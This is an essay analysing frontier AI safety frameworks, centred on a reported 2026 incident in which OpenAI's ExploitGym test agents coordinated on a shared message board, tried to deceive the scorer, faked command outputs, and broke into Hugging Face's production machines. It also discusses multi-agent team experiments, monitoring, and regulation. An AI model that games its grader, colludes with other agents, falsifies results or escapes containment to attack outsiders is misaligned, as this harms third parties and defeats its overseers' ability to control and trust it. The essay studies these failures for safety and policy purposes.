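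Anthropic could now easily add this practice to its policy, for example by promising not to put any model with abilities like these on general sale without such safeguards. It might reasonably want to stay flexible while the safeguards are new, but with a promise in place, outsiders would know what to expect from the next model, and staff could cite it if a future launch came under commercial pressure.

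The April restriction gave defenders a head start, but they have not finished repairing their software. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the Glasswing partners had found many flaws but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. Fable 5 had been on general sale since June. Anthropic had made a wider release depend on better safeguards against misuse, not on whether defenders had finished their repairs.

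## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's test agents

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of what outsiders might do with it. Three months later, while OpenAI was testing for a listed hazard, its test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI had never meant to release the model behind most of the attack.

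### What the agents did

An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a command line. In July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

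Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the research group Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened next. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task started a message board on an internal service the agents shared. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents found the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce any task's flag without carrying out the intended attack. But they had concluded from the published ExploitGym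 paper that the automated scorer would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated, so hundreds of them began looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so METR thinks the flag alone would have been enough to pass.

This work led to the attack on Hugging Face. Agents were looking there for records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scoring worked, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to a single machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

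OpenAI did not notice that its test agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken in, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. An alert on 19 July about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems led the company to connect its test agents to the break-in a day later.

METR and OpenAI disagree about the motive. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, while OpenAI's report describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, lists both motives but found wanting to understand the scorer more common. The motive matters because agents trying to deceive a scorer have a reason to falsify evidence about themselves. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked command results, although all the fakes it found were small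 and obvious tests.

METR's account has limits. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. About 5% of the agents ran on Sol, and the rest ran on the unreleased research model. METR found no lies in Sol's analysis but could not rule them out.

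### Which parts the framework anticipated

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 anticipated more of this than one might expect:

| Element of the incident | Treatment in the framework's categories | Listed? |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at cyberattacks | Tracked, with High and Critical thresholds | Yes |
| Escape from a restricted test environment | Named as a danger of High cyber ability combined with long-range autonomy | As part of the cyber category |
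| Working for days without human direction | Research category | No |
| Evading safeguards and falsifying records | Research category | No |
| Coordination between agents on separate tasks | No category; the nearest entry concerns collusion with models that oversee others | No |
| Attacking outsiders in order to pass a test | No category | No |
| Harm during testing | Covered fully at Critical, only partly at High | Partly |

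The entry on escape closely matches what happened. In it, OpenAI warned that a model able to get past sandboxing or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track and limit every other risk. Its Critical entry also mentions attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

The agents' motive is harder to fit into a predefined category. One research category, sandbagging, covers models that behave differently in tests than in real use, which could literally include cheating to get a higher score. But OpenAI planned to respond to sandbagging by assuming that the model was more capable than its score indicated. That response suits a model that underperforms, but does nothing about one that attacks another company to raise its score.

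The more serious gap concerns when safeguards apply. At the High level, the framework requires safeguards against misuse before external release, security controls, and safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". Only a few staff used the research model, so OpenAI could reasonably have thought the misalignment safeguards did not apply, even though it was running thousands of copies of the model. Only the Critical level requires safeguards throughout development, so a dangerous model below that level could be tested with fewer protections than it would need for public release.

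OpenAI had included escape in the framework because it would weaken the company's control over other hazards. That reason applies even when the first escape does little damage, so it applies to the break-in, even though OpenAI could fairly reply that the framework covers only severe harm and that the break-in did far too little damage to count.

Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, calls it an open secret among AI developers that they had long expected an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. The Decoder notes that METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies.

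### The model's rating and the ability of the group

OpenAI does not appear to have published a cyber rating for the research model before the incident. The closest thing is a general warning from December 2025, reported in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI was already planning as though its new models would pose that level of risk. If OpenAI applied this assumption to the research model, it had not cleared the model of high cyber risk.

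The December warning was largely about people misusing the models. OpenAI wrote that it expected "cyber misuse" to be possible with any leading model, and it described threat modelling as a way to identify how somebody could turn AI into a weapon. A company could take that danger seriously and still not expect its models to start an attack on their own.

A judgement that the model was below Critical could also have given false reassurance, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI had made that judgement. OpenAI was running ExploitGym partly to find out how capable the model was, so it had to take the risk of running the test before it knew.

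The result might have misled OpenAI even if the test had gone as planned. A model can meet the Critical threshold by devising and carrying out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI wrote afterwards that its agents had successfully attacked "hardened production environments". The 700 agents together seem to have come close to the threshold, and perhaps met it, but one agent alone might not have. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached by itself. A tester who examined the agents one at a time could therefore have reported, correctly, that each was below Critical.

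Sharing discoveries can greatly increase the number of agents that get into a system, even if it makes no agent more capable. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way in. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. If the agents are isolated, an average of 1.2 of them get in. If the first to succeed tells all the others, the average is about 840. Testing one agent would give an estimated risk of 0.1% in both cases.

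The agents in the Hugging Face break-in also did things for the group that an agent working alone would have had no reason to do. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help others cheat. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and others acted as recruiters, pressing agents that were near the end of their runs to sacrifice those runs. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they were inclined to help their peers.

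This is an example of emergent risk. Still, most of the agents OpenAI launched never found the board, and METR says it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped or distracted them. The agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one of the research model's training runs. Testing agents in isolation would have missed the danger, but someone reading the training records might have foreseen it.

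### Why nobody was monitoring the agents

OpenAI had a system for checking its models' written reasoning but was not using it on the research model. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

This admission of misplaced confidence doesn't show where the confidence came from. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the internal use of its leading models and on their main training runs. It considered this work the riskiest because those models had access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Test agents in a supposedly sealed environment would have looked safer by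 this standard.

The misjudgement therefore seems to have rested on trust in the containment and a ranking of workloads, not on a threshold result. The ranking was a kind of list, and it worked rather like the "safety-related" label at Three Mile Island, where equipment without the label escaped inspection. But OpenAI had drawn it up to ration monitoring, which is expensive, and a company with no capability thresholds would have faced the same choice about what to monitor.

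Some older evidence suggests that threshold results shaped OpenAI's confidence. In its April 2025 framework, the company wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy "in the areas tracked". That confidence was limited to those areas and to release. By December, the company had stopped relying on those limitations in cybersecurity. OpenAI has not published what staff said when they decided which runs to watch, and without that, the earlier clean results cannot be connected to the missing monitoring in July.

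*When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) doesn't quote a threshold result either. In the article, Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, argues that OpenAI relied on a static assessment of the model's intent made when the test began, and should have reassessed that intent as the agents gained new abilities. His criticism of the method is plausible, but the article appeared a month before OpenAI and METR published their findings.

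The warnings OpenAI received beforehand reflect worse on it than the missing monitoring does. Agents had been leaving notes for one another on the shared service since May, and on 26 May an internal team saw both this and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into the network, but the staff on call advised that the run need not be stopped. In early July the agents' activity took the service down, and responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the routes it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, although the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

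This is strong evidence that people took too little care, but weak evidence that a clean result was the reason, because by late June the staff faced an actual intrusion and no list of hazards could have shown that it was harmless. They may have thought hacking was normal during a hacking test, been reluctant to interrupt expensive work, or assumed that the repairs of 5 and 6 July had solved the problem. As with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, the people who saw the warning treated it as an equipment fault and did not pass on the most worrying part.

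METR could not resolve the question. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only a short period around the attack, and their agreement with the company excluded assessing how well its safeguards worked. The account of who knew what in May and June comes only from OpenAI, though much of it is unflattering to the company.

### The pauses, the new monitoring and the promised framework

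OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym runs on 20 July and all training and use of the research model on 25 July. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. OpenAI said Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack, although a different model from the same family had been involved in the 19 July intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that did not meet its stricter security requirements, as the framework required.

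On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold while it tried smaller ones. OpenAI gave both the break-in and the Astra result as reasons, so how much each contributed is unclear.

In the new monitoring, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes, and if staff cannot show within another 30 that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. The company now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and for any use of Astra with tools. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as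 the work it monitors.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when it gave them the instructions and software setup used in its products. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI got them after it knew what to look for. Monitoring is still a better remedy than another threshold would have been, because it can catch misconduct by a model whatever its rating. But monitoring also needs targets, and the published ones, such as data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, are all already familiar.

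According to Constantin, OpenAI said the framework no longer fits the systems it is building. In a milder written statement, OpenAI promises to "evolve" the framework and calls for an approach that builds on it and goes further. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version, which leaves the April 2025 text as the latest. OpenAI also has a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal duties and uses alongside the first.

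### Experiments on groups of agents

The Hugging Face incident was a single event with unusual causes, including impossible tasks and a model trained for persistence. Controlled experiments can show whether groups of agents behave differently from single agents in more ordinary work.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job to either one agent or a team of nine copies of the same model, with one manager and eight programmers. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so the agents had to either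 exceed the budget or miss at least half the cases.

Teams usually made less safe choices than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the team's sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17, so more capable models did not always make worse teams. A developer could not have predicted a team's behaviour from the single agent's score or from the same team's behaviour on another task.

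Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents caught cases at a rate 24 points higher than teams did, but the difference fell to about 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for those three behaviours. Diffusion of responsibility explained the news task less well. Neither asking agents to review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

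All the models in this study were Anthropic's, and another Claude model judged which agents had noticed or ignored a problem. The two goals were incompatible by design, so the experiment shows that teams make a different trade-off when they have to make one, but not how often they would have to in ordinary work.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that serve different people and have to share something. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared one coordinator acting for everybody with a team in which each person had their own agent. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, with teams whose members could send one another messages:

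| What the agents shared | Measure of success | One coordinator | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, group orders and travel bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular person's request about twice as often as the team did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases the agent had not read it before ordering. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed, compared with 46% when the team just tried again.

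The failures varied between settings. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better when they could not send messages, and stricter booking instructions raised their success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's. So poor results are not inevitable in groups. Paliskara and colleagues scored the outcomes mechanically, but they used AI models to help create the scenarios and to judge some of the behaviour, and did not check those judgements against human ones.

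*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that isolates the effect of grouping more clearly. Agents in groups of nine chose where to send their work, and each group could complete up to eight jobs. Each agent's instructions included a number. Groups using the Sol model completed an average of 5.1 jobs when all nine agents saw the same number and 7.3 when they saw different numbers. Both conditions used the same complete set of instructions, divided among the groups differently, and the agents chose the most popular option almost equally often, 160 out of 216 times in one condition and 158 in the other.

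For example, suppose an agent chooses one option when it sees an even number and the other when it sees an odd number. If every agent in a group sees the same number, they will all choose the same option, while a group that sees a mix of even and odd numbers will split between the two. Testing the agents one at a time would show the same behaviour in both conditions.

None of these experiments reproduces what happened at Hugging Face. Their teams mostly failed because agents did too little, ignored one another or got in one another's way, whereas OpenAI's test agents cooperated too well. A lead agent helped when researchers made it responsible for safety, but the coordinators among the agents on the message board organised the cheating. A developer that wants to test for emergent risk therefore has to run groups as well as single agents, and vary the members' goals and how they can communicate.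 This takes a lot of computation, since running 74 scenarios once each with a team of Opus 5 agents uses about 3.4 billion tokens. The testing also can't be complete for agents that belong to different people and companies, because no single developer knows which other agents theirs will meet.

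## How company frameworks and laws look for risks that are not on the list

A developer tests groups of agents, or anything else outside its thresholds, only if someone decides to. The European Union's code of practice requires companies to look for hazards beyond a named list. The laws in California and New York mostly leave that choice to the companies, which have promised very little in their own frameworks.

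### SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. It scored each one on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and 10% if it barely acknowledged it.

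Nine of the twelve companies monitored two to four areas of risk, usually some combination of weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Most did not explain why they had left out other areas. Every company scored between 0 and 10% on finding new kinds of risk. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 indicated that adversarial testing might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks", but none of the three described a process for finding them. No company scored above 10% for using its testers' discoveries to update its threat models. Testers could therefore discover a new hazard that the framework does not require the company to act on.

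OpenAI promised more in 2023 than in 2025. Its 2023 framework included a workstream for "unknown unknowns", according to AGORA. SaferAI gave the 2025 version no more than 10% for how it looks for risks that are not on the list.

Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median of 18%. It would still score poorly on new risks, where the best existing score was 10%.

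These scores rate documents, and companies may do more or less than they write down. The team did not count research papers or reports on individual models, since a company might do something once without promising to repeat it. Anthropic therefore got no credit for the open-ended red teaming it described in 2022. Conversely, xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual model report.

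The benchmark was also demanding, and the team calls it aspirational. It came from a proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, co-wrote the study. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Some of the documents are now out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version SaferAI assessed, and it must now explain in its Risk Reports how it chose which threats to assess. The study is good evidence that companies had not committed to a search, but it can't show how hard they were searching.

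### The European code's open-ended duty

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, and a company can show that it complies by signing the code of practice. The code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The code then requires signatories to look for risks beyond the four it names. A company must consider what its model could do to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include risks to public mental health and risks from concentrated power. The company must also consider lessons from monitoring released models and from accidents and near misses. It then decides which of the risks are systemic, for instance by asking whether they arise from the most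 advanced abilities and could spread widely. Any systemic risk needs the same kind of analysis as the four named ones.

The code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties, and mentions that models might collude or come into conflict with other AI systems. As written, this covers both a chatbot that gradually harms its users and a group of agents that cooperates in an attack. But the company still decides whether a risk is systemic. If it considers flattery carefully and concludes that the risk is not systemic, it has probably complied.

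The four categories in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, as listed by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, are the same as the code's four named risks. Harmful manipulation has therefore returned to an OpenAI framework about a year after the company stopped tracking persuasion. The code's list seems to have influenced the framework, but its open-ended duty has not led to a fifth category, although OpenAI may have considered other risks and rejected them.

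The framework is also weaker for internal models. OpenAI applies its procedures to released models, but to internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk comes from getting around oversight. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far the European duties would have applied to the research model that broke into Hugging Face.

### What counts as a catastrophe in California and New York

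California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or the model evades the control of its developer or user.

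New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature originally set the limit at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but amendments brought the definitions close to California's.

The word "foreseeable" excludes hazards that nobody could have anticipated, and the other conditions exclude many that people have:

| Harm | Catastrophic risk in California? | Covered by the European code? |
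|---|---|---|
| A chatbot worsens many users' mental health over a year | No, because there is no single incident | Possibly, as a risk to public health |
| Criminals direct a model in a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage | Probably not, because people are directing the model | Yes, as a cyberattack risk |
| Ten companies' chatbots together overload hospitals | No, because the harm builds up gradually | Possibly, if a company identifies the risk |
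| A model escapes and causes a fatal accident at a chemical plant | Yes, if the harm is large enough | Yes, as loss of control |

The rules on reporting incidents differ in a similar way. California requires developers to report four kinds of incident: harm from a catastrophic risk; theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury; loss of control that leads to death or injury; and certain kinds of deception by a model. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours. Under the European code, developers may have to report a single death or serious harm to someone's health even if the model contributed only indirectly. If a chatbot encouraged a user's suicide, its developer might therefore have to report the death in Europe but not in California.

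The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case because lawyers could argue either way about whether California's rule covers it. Nobody died or was injured, so it would fall under the rule only as deception. The rule covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to produce such behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to produce hacking, and some agents had falsified results and tried to mislead the scorer.

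A reasonable argument for narrow definitions is that a state that fines companies up to $1 million for a violation should tell them what they must do, and "look for anything that might go wrong" is hard to enforce. But California leaves most of a framework's content to the company. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Forlini that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". The law punishes a company for breaking a promise in its framework but not for omitting one. A company that promised to search for new hazards could be fined for a poor search, while a competitor that promised nothing could not, which gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks short.

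The Midas Project's complaint concerns a hazard that was on OpenAI's list. OpenAI promised to assign each new model a risk tier in all four categories, including loss of control. The group alleges that OpenAI published none for the major models it released after May 2026. OpenAI says it is confident it has complied.

Under some American proposals, companies would no longer write the list of risks themselves. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a government hazard scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, which agencies would test against real incidents. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory national rules based on capabilities. A government list would be harder for a company to shorten, but it would also be slower to change, and the EPA's list of drinking-water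 contaminants shows how long changes can take.

### Open-ended red teaming

Testers who are free to look for any kind of harm can find combinations of abilities that nobody thought to test together, and behaviour that appears only in unusual situations.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic let two copies of the model talk to each other without a task. The conversations nearly always turned to consciousness, and many ended in effusive gratitude and spiritual language. In separate tests where the model had a task or role, about 13% of conversations went the same way within 50 turns. The behaviour seems to have been harmless, but tests for weapons or hacking would not have revealed it, and testing one copy with single questions would probably have missed it too.

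Companies sometimes use "open-ended" in a narrower sense. OpenAI describes its work with independent laboratories as open-ended because the outside teams choose their own methods, but each team assesses a particular capability. For GPT-5, the subjects were long-running autonomy, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. Letting testers choose their methods helps show whether a limit is in the right place, but it is less likely to reveal a hazard outside the assigned subjects.

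Even an open-ended search can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 conversations, a team that holds 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it. A product with ten million conversations a day would produce the same harm a thousand times daily. Testers also have to recognise the harm. A flattering answer can look friendly to someone who reads it once, and a two-week test cannot show what a year of such answers does to a person.

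### Incident reports

Incident reports can reveal harms that testers did not imagine, because the people who file them are not following a test plan. They are especially useful for harms that depend on interactions outside the company, but they come only after something has gone wrong.

OpenAI learned about its agents' attack on Hugging Face partly in this way, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in when OpenAI linked it to its agents. The investigation that followed revealed how hundreds of agents had worked together, a behavior that no OpenAI threshold covered.

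A reporting system gives the most warning when it collects near misses. The aviation industry learned this after a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after misunderstanding the approach in a similar way. United had warned its own pilots but had no national system for telling others. In 1976 American authorities set up a confidential national system, run by NASA, that gives pilots some protection from penalties when they report mistakes. By contrast, three of California's four incident categories require harm to have occurred.

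Near misses are useful only if somebody records what was important about them, which the NRC failed to do after Davis-Besse. New hazards could go unrecorded in the same way if a form makes companies choose from a list of known ones, so the form should also have space for a plain description.

In guidelines released in September 2026, OpenAI promised to disclose the findings of investigations into serious misalignment and to notify affected outsiders as soon as possible. This is welcome, but OpenAI must first notice an incident and decide that it is serious.

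### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators used to see mainly what a company chose to send them. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help competitors or malicious people, so it wanted evaluators to see that material and report their conclusions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described assessments of the company's safeguards, monitoring and model alignment by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

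METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whole companies instead of single models. Companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not anyone is releasing a model. This approach can find dangers that arise during research, which an evaluator who arrives shortly before a product launch would miss.

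The first published results concern a hazard Anthropic had already listed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This is a useful correction from reviewers who could see evidence that the public could not. METR's reconstruction of the agents' message board at OpenAI is the best example of outside evaluators finding something unlisted, but METR did that work after the attack.

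Their access also makes it hard for readers to check what they say. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and say that evidence was missing, which is much better than silence. But readers have to trust METR's judgement, especially since it reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

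An evaluator who works inside a company may be most useful as someone worried staff can talk to. In several earlier cases, including Davis-Besse and the OpenAI update that made its model flatter users, somebody inside already knew about the hazard. OpenAI's arrangements for embedded assessors let them talk with employees. If those conversations can go beyond the assessors' agreed subjects, they might uncover more unlisted hazards than another set of tests would.

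### Gradual release

Releasing a model to a few people first limits the damage from a hazard nobody predicted, as staggered dosing does in a drug trial. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards in stages. The company contains models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff start using them, and adds protections against large-scale misuse when it releases them publicly.

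Microsoft discovered a problem this way in February 2023, when it opened a preview of its Bing chatbot to a limited group. Users found that the chatbot could become hostile in long conversations, and it told one journalist that it loved him. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges. It could do this without first understanding the cause, and before the chatbot had reached most of Bing's users.

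The method works less well for harms that also happen without AI. Suppose a new version of ChatGPT causes one extra case of psychosis or mania for every 100,000 users, and OpenAI gives it to 1% of its 800 million weekly users. Those eight million people would have 80 extra cases. But OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users already show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which is about 5,600 people in a group that size. If OpenAI compared this group with eight million users of the old version, the difference in cases would typically vary by about 106 from chance alone, so 80 more would not stand out.

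With 400 million people in each group, there would be 4,000 extra cases and chance variation would be only about 750, so the harm would be clear. But by then 4,000 people would have suffered it. This calculation assumes that OpenAI can count the cases accurately, which it cannot yet do.

Gradual release also works only if the company watches for the right thing. OpenAI ran a small trial of an update that made its model more flattering, but the trial measured what people liked, so it made a bad update look better. Gradual release also can't prevent harm that occurs before anyone outside the company gets the model, as happened at Hugging Face.

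### Safety cases and the burden of proof

A simple threshold policy lets a developer continue unless its tests show that a model is dangerous, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show that the model is safe enough before continuing. The difference matters when the evidence is poor. If a faulty test misses a dangerous ability, the model passes under a simple threshold policy, but a safety case would also require the developer to show that the test would have detected the ability if the model had it.

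A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "we can safely continue this training run". The developer breaks the claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for advanced AI usually rely on three kinds of argument: that the model lacks dangerous abilities, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had them, and that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

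The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities has the same weakness as a clean test result, because the developer must decide which abilities to test. Safeguards are more promising for unlisted hazards. For example, a sealed computer system can stop an agent from attacking outsiders even if the developer did not predict why it would try.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines use all of this to some extent. They require documentation for a training run of how the team trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review that follows. Another member of staff looks for holes in the argument and estimates the risk separately in a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review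 the documents, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. OpenAI must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if somebody later discovers a problem that undermines the argument, such as a new security flaw.

OpenAI had already taken a similar approach in August, when it kept its largest planned run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment". It did not say that anyone had shown the run to be dangerous.

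The dissent report is the most promising part for finding unlisted hazards, because it gives someone the job of asking what the team forgot. An employee who worried about agents leaving one another notes could have recorded the concern there, and the team would have had to reply. But the dissenter works for the same company, and the monitoring OpenAI requires is meant to catch known types of misbehaviour. A team could follow every guideline and still not notice a new type that its containment failed to stop.

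### Why a safety case also needs a list

Long (2026) points out in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers begin a safety case by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for. They never address the risks outside the boundary if it is too narrow, and have to answer for things they cannot control if it is too wide. They also usually limit the argument to particular conditions and the system's intended use.

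If OpenAI had drawn the boundary around one agent and its sealed workspace, it could have made a good safety argument for that agent without considering the message board the agents built together. For a chatbot, a boundary around the model would leave out what happens to a user over six months. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also limits a safety case to a given context, and a new hazard may well come from outside that context.

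A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case was only about a year old, and Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that about 40% of the hazards in it were still open when the manufacturer handed over its work. According to the review, people widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and this assumption turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. This is unusually direct evidence of overconfidence, but people were already confident before the safety case was written, and preparing it did not lead them to check.

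In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an essay for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) expects something similar with AI. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Companies under pressure to continue would rely on unprincipled judgements that auditors would find hard to reject, and would then carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Westover also worries that they would avoid tests that might reveal bad behaviour, because such results could stop their work, and that this would create a false sense of security.

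These are predictions, and OpenAI's guidelines are too new to test them. Some of the incentives Westover describes already exist under threshold policies, since a company that finds a dangerous ability has to pay for safeguards. But a safety case might make the problem worse by producing a more impressive document. Westover would prefer to slow AI research generally, for example by barring companies from doing it with models less than six months old. This would give people time to find unlisted hazards, but it would also delay useful research on safe models, and the delay might have to be long.

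### Auditing a duty to search

The strongest practical argument for a list is that an outside auditor can check, for example, whether a company ran its biological weapons test and what the model scored. It is much harder to check whether a company has looked hard enough for hazards that nobody has described. A company could write that it had "considered emerging risks" after a single meeting. If a search finds nothing, the hazards may not exist or the search may have been poor.

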